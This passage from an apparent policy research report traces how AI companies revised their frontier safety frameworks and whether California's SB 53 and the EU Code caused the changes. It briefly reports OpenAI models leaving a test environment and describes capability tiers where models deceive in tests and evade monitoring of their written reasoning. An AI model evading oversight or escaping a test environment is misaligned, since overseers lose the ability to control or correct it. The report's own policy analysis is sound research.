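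Zhu first checked each company's framework page and version history, then its announcement posts, and then the Internet Archive's record of when it had captured each page. Zhu also used third-party trackers to find candidate documents, but never relied on a tracker alone or assumed that a gap in the version numbers meant a version was missing.

An archive capture from 20 March shows that a document existed by then, not that the company published it that day. If the previous capture, from 1 March, has the older text, the company made the change between the two dates. When a law's date also falls in that gap, the archive can't show whether the change came before or after it.

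The next step is to save each file and compute its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Altering one character produces a completely different hash, so anyone can confirm that they are reading the same file. But the hash also changes when the commitments stay materially the same, as when Microsoft replaced its first framework in February 2025 with a copy that repaired some broken text. Zhu therefore also extracted and compared the plain text of every file.

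The collection lists 43 framework files and nine companion documents (related policies such as Anthropic's separate compliance document). Zhu could not retrieve three of the nine. All three are earlier versions of Anthropic's compliance document, and the company has withdrawn them from the portal where it hosts the current one. Anyone who plans to trace a company's behaviour can avoid such gaps by saving its documents on the day they appear.

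### New text under an old label

Nine of the 43 framework files are unannounced replacements, meaning that the company posted a changed file at the same web address, or under the same version number, without relabeling it. Most of the edits were trivial. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's name, and OpenAI changed some punctuation.

Zhu judged two edits material in Meta's replacement of version 1.1 of its framework. The original framework covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In a copy dated 28 March 2025, Meta had deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the frontier. Meta also changed the trigger for its promise not to release a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

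Edits like these can mislead researchers about causes as well as content. Meta published its next labelled version in April 2026. Someone comparing only that version with the February 2025 original would see the narrower scope and could easily attribute it to the EU Code or SB 53, but Meta made the edit before either set of rules was final.

### Matching commitments between versions

After collecting the files, the tracer compares them one commitment at a time. Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which the company undertakes to do something, at any strength from "must" down to "may". A plain description of practice, such as "we test every model", counts as the strongest kind. For each commitment in the older version, the tracer looks for the passage in the newer one that covers the same thing, even if the company has renumbered or reworded it. The tracer then searches the newer version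 for commitments that the older one lacks, and checks the companion documents in case a missing commitment has only moved.

A change is material if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording at the same strength is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because that list defines the commitment's scope, but not if it begins with "for example". If a company made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu coded it as weakened.

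Zhu then checked each material change to see whether someone who read only the company's revision account would learn of it. A revision account is the company's own statement of what it changed, such as a changelog, a marked-up copy or an announcement.

| Code | What the reader would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That this commitment changed, and in which direction | Naver, a South Korean internet company, dropped its goal of evaluating systems every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance. Its press release explained that separate criteria had replaced the performance-based one |
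| Partially announced | Which commitment or kind of commitment changed, but not how | Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened" |
| Silent | Nothing that identifies the change | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this |

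### What companies changed and what they announced

Zhu traced 710 commitment instances through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. The companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. That share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out.

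The companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so the frameworks did not necessarily shrink. With these additions included, slightly under half of all the material changes reduced what a company had promised.

Eight of the twelve pairs had a revision account. The other four were all xAI's, which published none. The eight pairs with accounts contained 392 material changes, counting additions. The accounts left out 30% of these changes entirely. For about another third, they named the general area but didn't say what had changed in it. If these partial announcements count as unannounced, the unannounced share rises to 64%. If the test is only whether the account identifies which sections changed, the two figures fall to 20% and 49%.

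On the strict reading, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, which is no real difference. So companies left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings, but when they did mention a changed commitment, they were less likely to make clear that it had weakened than that it had strengthened. Zhu does not infer an intention to conceal, since the people who write changelogs may just be most interested in what is new.

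Longer accounts were not much more complete. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to omit a smaller share of the changes, though eight pairs are too few to measure that relationship well. Only a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, leaves nothing out. Of these companies, only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it did not publish one for its largest revision.

These results limit how far a tracer can rely on a company's own account. A list of changes taken from changelogs will include too many strengthenings, and someone using it may conclude that the laws around that time made frameworks stricter. The results also matter for smoking-gun tests, because if a company clearly identifies only about a third of its changes, its failure to credit a law for one of the others is very weak evidence that no law was involved.

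### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model helped with the first pass over the 710 rows. Zhu reviewed 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Three fresh runs of the same model then differed from at least one code in 249 rows. Zhu re-examined those rows, had new copies of the model code them again without access to the earlier answers, and resolved the remaining differences.

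The strict rate fell slightly in this process, from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate depends heavily on where the coder draws the line between a vague mention of a change and no mention, so the 30% is much less reliable than the 64%.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was measured on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and 0.92 on what had happened to the commitment. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is therefore more reliable than either estimate of how often companies did not announce changes.

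The only human coder was Zhu, who wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. The other coders were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, wrote the frameworks behind 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has released the coding materials so others can repeat the coding. There is also no comparison with other regulated industries, so nobody can yet say whether 64% is unusually high.

### Adding the laws and the rival events

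It is best to code the changes before comparing them with the laws, so that the laws don't bias the coding. The table below combines the publication dates in Zhu's collection with the main legal events of 2025.

| Date | Company documents | Rules and other events |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | | SB 53 introduced |
| 3–17 February 2025 | Eight companies publish a framework, a draft or a new version, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul commitments |
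| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's framework, version 2 | |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | |
| 8 July 2025 | | Amended SB 53 requires published safety protocols |
| 10 July 2025 | | Final EU Code published |
| 2 August 2025 | | EU duties begin |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI's framework, first final version | |
| 13 September 2025 | | Legislature passes SB 53 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | |
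| 29 September 2025 | | Governor signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic's compliance document | |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI's renamed framework | |
| 1 January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |

The cluster in February 2025 shows why the record should include other events that could explain when companies published. Eight of the twelve companies published within about two weeks, just when their Seoul promises fell due. SB 53 was then a bill a few weeks old and the EU Code was unfinished, so neither plausibly explains the timing. A full timeline for one company would also date other possible causes, such as model releases and incidents.

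It makes sense to ask about the order of events only once this record is in place. DeepMind's version 3.0, for instance, appeared after the final EU Code and after California's legislators had passed SB 53, but a week before the governor signed it. Whether SB 53 could have influenced version 3.0 depends on when a law starts to have effects.

### When a law starts to matter

Companies prepare for laws in advance, so a record that starts at the effective date usually starts too late, and even the date of the final text can be too late. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, describes the bill as amended on 8 July. That version already required large developers to publish a "safety and security protocol", release a transparency report with each new model, and justify any material change to the protocol within 30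 days. The amendments of 5 September created the Act under its present name, but the 30-day rule had been in the bill for two months by then. A company that adopted such a rule in August could have taken it from the bill.

Each clause therefore needs its own starting date, which is the date of the first public draft that contained it. LegiScan records seven rounds of amendments to SB 53 between February and September 2025. In July the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final Act lowered the threshold to 50. The committee wanted annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final Act doesn't require them.

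Details that legislators later changed can help show when a bill influenced a company. If a company had built its autumn 2025 framework around a threshold of 100 deaths, that would suggest its staff were working from the July draft. The bill's term for the document also changed, from "safety and security protocol" in July to "frontier AI framework" in the final text. Meta had called its own document a *Frontier AI Framework* since February, so it can't have taken the name from the statute.

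The record could start even earlier, with SB 1047, a broader forerunner of SB 53 that its author introduced in February 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. That bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to accept outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but wrote in the veto message that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and then convened a working group that published its recommendations in June 2025. A company that followed these events had good reason to expect some law about safety protocols well before anyone drafted SB 53.

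An earlier starting date makes the test easier to pass, however. If the starting date is February 2024, the only frameworks in Zhu's collection that are too early for a California bill to have influenced are Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's first framework, both from 2023. A company also takes a risk by changing its framework in anticipation of a law, because the bill can fail, as SB 1047 did. The claim that a company changed its framework in response to an unsigned bill needs support beyond the dates, such as a clause that matches the draft's wording or a statement that the company was preparing for the law.

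### The split at 1 January 2026

Zhu's data also allow a crude before-and-after comparison. In the three pairs whose later version came out before SB 53 took effect, 60% of material changes were silent on the strict reading, compared with 67% in the five pairs completed afterwards. The share of weakenings among changes to existing commitments fell slightly, from 78% to 72%.

Most of the seven-point increase in the silent share comes from a change in which companies were revising their frameworks, so it does not show that SB 53 made companies less open. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and their combined silent share went from 61% to 63%, with Anthropic's rising and DeepMind's falling.

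The dividing line is also doubtful, because DeepMind's September 2025 revision counts as "before" even though the EU Code's changelog requirement had applied since August. The comparison also omits four revisions that Anthropic published with redlines in 2026. Including them would have lowered the later figure.

The lack of improvement also does not show that companies ignored SB 53, because a company can write the justification the Act requires without listing what changed. Zhu recommends that legislators require companies to list each material change and its direction. If companies left fewer changes unmentioned after such a rule took effect, that would be much better evidence that the rule had worked, particularly if companies not covered by it showed no similar improvement.

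### Practices that existed before the law

A rule can't have started a practice that a company had already adopted. Applying this hoop test requires a baseline, a record of what each company was doing before the rule could have influenced it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) comes close to providing a dated record of what companies published. METR checked the twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development and a procedure for updates. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine. xAI had six, lacking conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and a schedule for evaluations.

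December 2025 is before SB 53 took effect but well after companies could read its main provisions, so the relevant date is that of the version METR examined. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, METR used versions from May 2025 or earlier, so the July draft of SB 53 can't have led those companies to adopt any of the nine elements. For xAI and DeepMind, it used versions from August and September, which are too late to serve as a baseline for either set of rules.

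The February 2025 version of DeepMind's framework is a safer baseline than version 3.0 for measuring the EU Code's effect. In version 3.0, DeepMind promises an update at least once a year, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe the adequacy of the Framework" has been materially undermined. The Code sets out the same condition in almost the same words, which suggests that DeepMind had already written part of the Code into its framework. Using version 3.0 as the baseline would count an effect of the Code as existing practice.

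The result also depends on how narrowly the tracer defines the practice. METR found provisions for accountability in all twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' frameworks on 65 more detailed criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. If OpenAI later added an internal audit of its risk management, a tracer who had recorded only "accountability" would miss the change and wrongly rule out the EU Code as a possible cause.

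Both baselines record written commitments, but a company may have followed a practice before committing to it. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harms nobody has listed in advance, in a 2022 research paper but not in the framework they scored. If Anthropic added this testing to a framework after a law required it, the law might have caused the commitment but not the practice. Companies can also drop commitments. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, but OpenAI later removed it from the text. A baseline from a single date would miss that history, so it is better to check several earlier versions.

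A rule may be the reason a company has kept a practice it adopted before the rule existed, so dismissing the rule because the practice came first can understate its effect. In the revisions Zhu traced, companies weakened, removed or relocated roughly four in ten of their existing commitments. SB 53 makes it harder for companies to drop the practices it requires, but they remain free to drop the rest.

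That difference offers a way to test for preservation. If the law is preserving commitments, companies should keep the ones it requires more often than similar ones it doesn't, and the gap should be wider than it was before the law. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, which SB 53 does not require, but kept publishing a framework, which SB 53 does require. The law could have preserved the framework, but the facts fit equally well if Anthropic found publishing much less burdensome than pausing. Distinguishing these explanations would take many such pairs of commitments, with both commitments in each pair about equally burdensome for the company to keep.

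## Anthropic: a legal document beside a voluntary policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It now maintains both the RSP, which is voluntary, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, a compliance document for SB 53 and other laws. Two months after publishing the compliance document, Anthropic rewrote the RSP and loosened most of its commitments.

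SB 53 might have caused the second document, changed what Anthropic does, or contributed to the loosening. The evidence and the verdict differ for each claim. The dates below come from Zhu's collection and Anthropic's announcements.

| Date | Voluntary policy and related events | Compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53 | |
| 4 December 2025 | Policy on reporting breaches of the RSP | |
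| 19 December 2025 | | Version 1 |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | |
| 2 March 2026 | | Version 1.1 |
| 24 March 2026 | Anthropic posts a revised reporting policy | |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | |
| 8 June 2026 | | Version 1.2 |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | |
| 24 July 2026 | | Version 2 |

### Why Anthropic wrote a second framework

Anthropic began its announcement of the compliance document by saying that SB 53 would take effect on 1 January. It described the document as its "compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to set out such plans.

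Microsoft may have used the law as an excuse for a longer review interval, but Anthropic had nothing to excuse, because it was publishing an additional document containing promises that California could enforce. It is hard to see why Anthropic would have called that document a compliance framework if no law had required one. Its title and stated purpose are close to conclusive evidence that the law caused it.

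The main rival explanation is the EU Code, which Anthropic had signed and presumably counts among the "other regulatory requirements". The document contains elements of both sets of rules. Zhu found that section 7.1 commits Anthropic to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The 30-day justification requirement follows SB 53 almost word for word. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the 30-day deadline probably came from the statute.

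SB 53 does not require a changelog, and Zhu treats that part of the clause as a step beyond the law. But the EU Code does require one, so Anthropic may have combined the two rules. Its changelog also uses the European term "systemic risk" rather than SB 53's "catastrophic risk". In March 2026, Anthropic added tiers for harmful manipulation, which only the EU Code covers. METR (2025) had already combined the two rules in a draft model framework that marks which passages derive from the EU Code and which from SB 53.

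We can be highly confident that SB 53 caused Anthropic to publish a compliance document in December 2025. SB 53 required a public framework by 1 January. The EU Code required a framework by August, but Anthropic could have satisfied it by giving the framework to the AI Office and publishing at most a summary. The document's contents probably reflect both sets of rules.

The wording is weaker evidence than the title and date because Zhu's copy is the July 2026 version. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the document included the 30-day clause in December. Anthropic does keep every version of the RSP since 2023 on its website, so changes to its voluntary promises are easier to check than changes to its legal ones.

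Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework that SB 53 requires, although the law doesn't require two documents. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and to handle differing legal requirements "through separate documents". A footnote adds that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, such as an existential threat, and leaves statutory definitions to the compliance document. An incident that kills 60 people could meet California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's. Separating the documents is reasonable, but it keeps the voluntary promises out of the one that California enforces.

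### Whether the law changed what Anthropic does

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" it and many other frontier companies already followed. In December it described much of the compliance document as an "evolution" of what it had done for years. A company that wants a bill to pass has a reason to present the duties as easy to meet. But Anthropic's RSP and system cards are older than the bill, so neither practice began because of the law.

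SB 53 is more likely to have changed how Anthropic's policies treat cyberattacks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the previous RSP, version 2.2, listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment" but not as a formal risk category. The compliance document covers cyber offence as one of its main risks, with tiers for measuring a model's capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to cover cyberattacks, so it probably helped to make this a formal commitment. However, the EU Code requires the same, and Claude's growing cyber skills would have given Anthropic a reason to act anyway. The new tiers also don't show that Anthropic ran new tests.

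The later revisions suggest that the compliance document follows Anthropic's practice more than it shapes it. Its three updates came six, 13 and 16 days after updates to the RSP. On 26 May Anthropic revised the RSP's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". On 8 June it revised the compliance document's threshold and gave the same reason, word for word. In July it said it was changing the compliance document's threshold for automated research "to align with" RSP 3.4.

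If the law were causing Anthropic to change its thresholds, we would expect at least some changes to appear first in the compliance document. The changes to these two thresholds appeared first in the voluntary policy. This is only moderate evidence that the law didn't cause them, because a single team could have decided on the changes to both documents and published the voluntary policy first for convenience.

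The law's effect on disclosure is harder to judge. RSP 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models every three to six months, including some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents broadly resemble what SB 53 requires in confidential summaries of internal-use risk and what the EU Code requires in reports to the AI Office. The schedules are also similar, since California's normal interval is three months and the EU Code's is six. Once a company has to prepare this material for regulators, publishing a version of it takes less work.

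But Anthropic had already published similar reports. In May 2025 it published a long report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which were protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before RSP 3.0. The law may have influenced the schedule and scope of the Risk Reports, but the evidence that it caused them is weak.

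The public can't see the clearest changes in Anthropic's practice. Without SB 53, Anthropic would have had no reason to send California regular summaries of the risks from its internal models, or to report incidents to a state emergency office. If Anthropic is complying, the law has changed what the company tells the state, but nothing in the public record shows that the law changed which tests it runs.

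### The policy for reporting breaches

Anthropic's *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, dated 4 December 2025, sets out how staff can report suspected breaches of the RSP. It appeared four weeks before SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect, so the law is an obvious possible cause. The policy may also have come from Anthropic's promise of such a reporting process in earlier versions of the RSP, or from pressure by campaigners, who in 2025 were urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

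The timing is about equally consistent with the law and the campaign, but the policy's subject matter fits the earlier promise better. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the Act or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, whereas Anthropic named its policy after the RSP. When Anthropic posted the revised version in March 2026, it said it had expanded the reporting channels, added a way to make informal inquiries and aligned the policy with RSP 3.0, but it did not mention the law. In July, it still described its anonymous channel as a way to report potential violations of its RSP commitments.

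One detail in RSP 3.0 does match SB 53. Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and the law requires large developers to share internal whistleblower reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. But boards often meet quarterly, so the match would be fairly likely even without the law and is only weak evidence that the law influenced the policy.

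Neither the law nor the earlier promise explains why Anthropic made the policy public. SB 53 requires an internal channel, which a company can run without publishing its rules. The campaign is the best explanation, but the only evidence is that Anthropic published the policy after campaigners demanded it. Most plausibly, Anthropic would have had a reporting policy anyway, public pressure encouraged it to publish the text, and SB 53 affected the timing and perhaps some details.

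### Whether enforceable promises led to looser ones

Zhu traced 69 commitments from RSP 2.2 to RSP 3.0 and found that only nine did not materially change. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 and strengthened four. It also added 26, for a total of 86 material changes.

The change to Anthropic's position on pausing attracted the most attention. Anthropic had indicated that it would stop training or deploying a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, although a footnote let it relax this commitment if competitors did not have similar safeguards. Under RSP 3.0, it promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Its most demanding security standards became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower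 any protections already in place.

SB 53 could have contributed because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If the RSP had been Anthropic's framework under the law, training a model after promising to pause would have been a violation. A company can avoid that risk by softening the promise or moving it to a document the state does not enforce, so making promises enforceable may lead companies to promise less.

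Anthropic's decision to keep two documents fits the hypothesis, but it also weakens the link between SB 53 and the later loosening of the RSP. Once the compliance document existed, Anthropic could keep ambitious promises in the RSP at much lower legal risk, so it had less need to soften them. Some risk remained because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A lawyer might worry about a public promise to pause if the company no longer intended to keep it.

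Anthropic gives a different reason in RSP 3.0. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his own views in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), published the day the new policy was released. He argues that the old policy had design flaws. He reports that Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without pausing or something close to it. Because crossing a threshold could have been so damaging to the company,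 he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not crossed it. He also thought the policy was drawing effort away from more useful safety work.

He does not mention legal exposure, but that is only slight evidence against the hypothesis, since employees seldom publish their lawyers' advice. His start date is stronger evidence. He says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, when SB 53 was a few weeks old, and legislators did not add the duty to publish safety protocols until July. If his date is right, the claim that SB 53 started the rewrite fails a hoop test, though the law could still have influenced later drafts.

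Anthropic also left version 2.2, including its pause commitment, in force for nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect on 1 January. If the main aim had been to avoid legal liability for the commitment, it would have made more sense to remove it before that date.

We can use these two facts to make a rough estimate of the probability that, without SB 53, Anthropic would not have loosened the RSP in a similar way at about the same time. We start from even odds, and all the probabilities below are illustrative.

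| Evidence | Probability if the law was needed | Probability if it was not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Work began in February 2025 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| The pause commitment outlasted 1 January | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.57 to 0.86 |

Multiplying the ratios leaves a probability of between 16% and 36% that the law was needed.

Anthropic's history supports the lower end. When it moved from RSP 1.0 to 2.0 in October 2024, it weakened, removed or relocated 47 of the 57 existing commitments that it materially changed. One of them, a promise to pause, became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own policy's deadline, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. No law penalised that delay, so a developer can find a public promise uncomfortable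 enough to revise even when nobody can enforce it. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because SB 1047, California's earlier safety bill, was before the legislature for much of 2024.

Anthropic has since also revised goals that have no legal force. RSP 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic explicitly says are not hard commitments. By July 2026, Anthropic had reprioritized some of them and said it doubted that isolated computer networks, one of the ideas it was pursuing, would be feasible within one or two years.

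Anthropic's lobbying is also some evidence that it does not generally want to avoid enforceable duties. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that governments needed to do more. In the accompanying proposal, Anthropic (2026) opposed giving companies immunity from state law merely because they complied with a federal regime. However, a company can want strict rules for everyone and still avoid being the only one bound by a strict promise, and Anthropic's collective-action argument would predict both.

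Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence for settling the question. If a draft from before July 2025 had already dropped the pause commitment, the law was almost certainly unnecessary for that change. An email from a lawyer recommending that the commitment be removed because of SB 53 would be very strong evidence that the law caused the change.

Anthropic's choice of which promises to soften is also evidence. If enforceability was the cause, we would expect it to have softened the promises that are easiest to prove broken, such as deadlines and numerical triggers, whereas if Karnofsky is right, we would expect it to have softened those it thought it could not keep. The softened security standards for future models fit Karnofsky's account. But Anthropic also dropped a rule requiring a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training.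 That promise was precise and probably achievable. The regular Risk Reports partly replace it, and the announcement of RSP 3.0 does not mention its removal.

The law more plausibly influenced the policy's scope. RSP 3.0 no longer covers nuclear, radiological or cyber risks, which remain in the compliance document. Anthropic gives no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may no longer consider these risks likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it has in mind. If Anthropic had only one framework, it could not have dropped them, because SB 53 requires it to cover them. Having a second document therefore made it easier to narrow the voluntary policy. It also meant that Anthropic still had written commitments on these risks after removing them from the RSP. The law may have contributed to both effects.

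### How the security audits moved

The strongest evidence for the enforceability hypothesis is a less prominent change. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to develop plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. It expected the audits to include independent validation of its risk assessments, checks on a sample of its security controls, and tests by "industry-renowned" experts recognised in competitive challenges.

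These commitments are absent from RSP 3.0. Zhu found a partial counterpart in the compliance document, where Anthropic writes that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" and lists methods such as penetration testing and third-party risk assessments. Zhu first coded the commitment as removed and later as relocated. Anthropic does not connect the two passages in its account of RSP 3.0.

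The new wording is firmer in one way, because it replaces "develop plans to" and "we expect" with a plain statement of what happens. But it drops the sampling, the reports to management and the standard for outside experts, so it would be much harder to show that Anthropic had broken the commitment, which is what a careful lawyer would want in a document the state can enforce.

The wording doesn't show that Anthropic audits its security less. Anthropic's May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards has a section on audits, and Anthropic promises in RSP 3.0 to maintain or improve those protections. The compliance text dates from July 2026, so Anthropic may have used more specific language in December and changed it later. The evidence moderately supports the claim that SB 53 led Anthropic to write a vaguer commitment, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the audits themselves.

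Few other commitments moved in this way. Zhu found only eight relocations across all the companies' revisions, so relocations account for at most eight of the 56 commitments that Anthropic loosened in RSP 3.0. It weakened or removed the rest.

### When company practice shapes the law

Anthropic's practices and SB 53 resemble each other partly because companies adopted such practices before the law did. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), partly to try out practices that governments could later require. He now sees a requirement to have "an RSP-ish policy" as a substantial part of the most promising regulation. He also says that legislators can much more easily require what developers already do, and that they have come nowhere near requiring specific ambitious safeguards or pauses. Williams and Freund likewise describe the companies'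 frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

This is reverse causation, in which a practice that a law appears to have produced helped to produce the law. The order in which each feature first appeared helps to show whether companies influenced the law or the law influenced companies. Published frameworks and system cards started with companies and were then taken up in the statute. The 30-day justification was in the bill by July 2025 and appears in Anthropic's compliance document, so it passed from the bill to the company.

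Anthropic may also have influenced the law by endorsing SB 53. It did so three days after the amendments that created the Act and five days before the final Senate vote, so the endorsement may have helped the bill pass but came too late to shape most of the text. In the endorsement, Anthropic also asked for provisions the bill lacked, including more detailed disclosure of tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Earlier in 2025 it had proposed a federal law with several of the same main parts: published frameworks, system cards, whistleblower protections and an exemption for smaller developers. This overlap may exist because California's legislators drew on Anthropic's ideas, or because both drew on what companies were already doing.

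Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't change the verdict on its compliance document, since a company can help bring about a law that then requires it to write something. But it makes Anthropic a poor guide to how much the law changed other companies. Businesses tend to support rules they can easily meet, so a law will probably have little immediate effect on a company that campaigned for it. Anthropic argued for SB 53 mainly as a constraint on the future, warning that without it companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

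## OpenAI: a new framework and the tests it reported

OpenAI also keeps one framework of its own and another for regulators. It published the second nearly five months after SB 53 took effect, which makes the timing harder to explain than Anthropic's, whose equivalent came out two weeks before the law took effect. But OpenAI has released several major models since publishing the document, so outsiders can check whether it changed the tests the company reports.

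OpenAI's voluntary policy is the Preparedness Framework, which it updated to version 2 on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as a process for tracking capabilities "that could introduce new risks of severe harm". The framework tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Version 2 predates SB 53's duty to publish safety protocols, so that duty can't explain anything in it.

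| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex; a watchdog alleges a breach of SB 53 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 system card |
| 28 May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| 26 June and 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 system cards (preview and full release) |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models left a test environment |
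| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins |
| 21 August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra system card |
| 14 September 2026 | The watchdog's further allegations become public |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 system card |

### Four categories and three tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers four categories of risk. Cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are the two familiar ones. The third is harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI had stopped tracking this kind of risk in April 2025. The fourth is loss of control, which OpenAI defines as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for three of the four categories.

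| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Substantial help to small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
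| CBRN | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Enough help for a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks at below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Works at about expert level; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |
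| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. It also describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The CBRN tiers mostly cover biology and chemistry, because much of the information needed to study nuclear weapons is classified.

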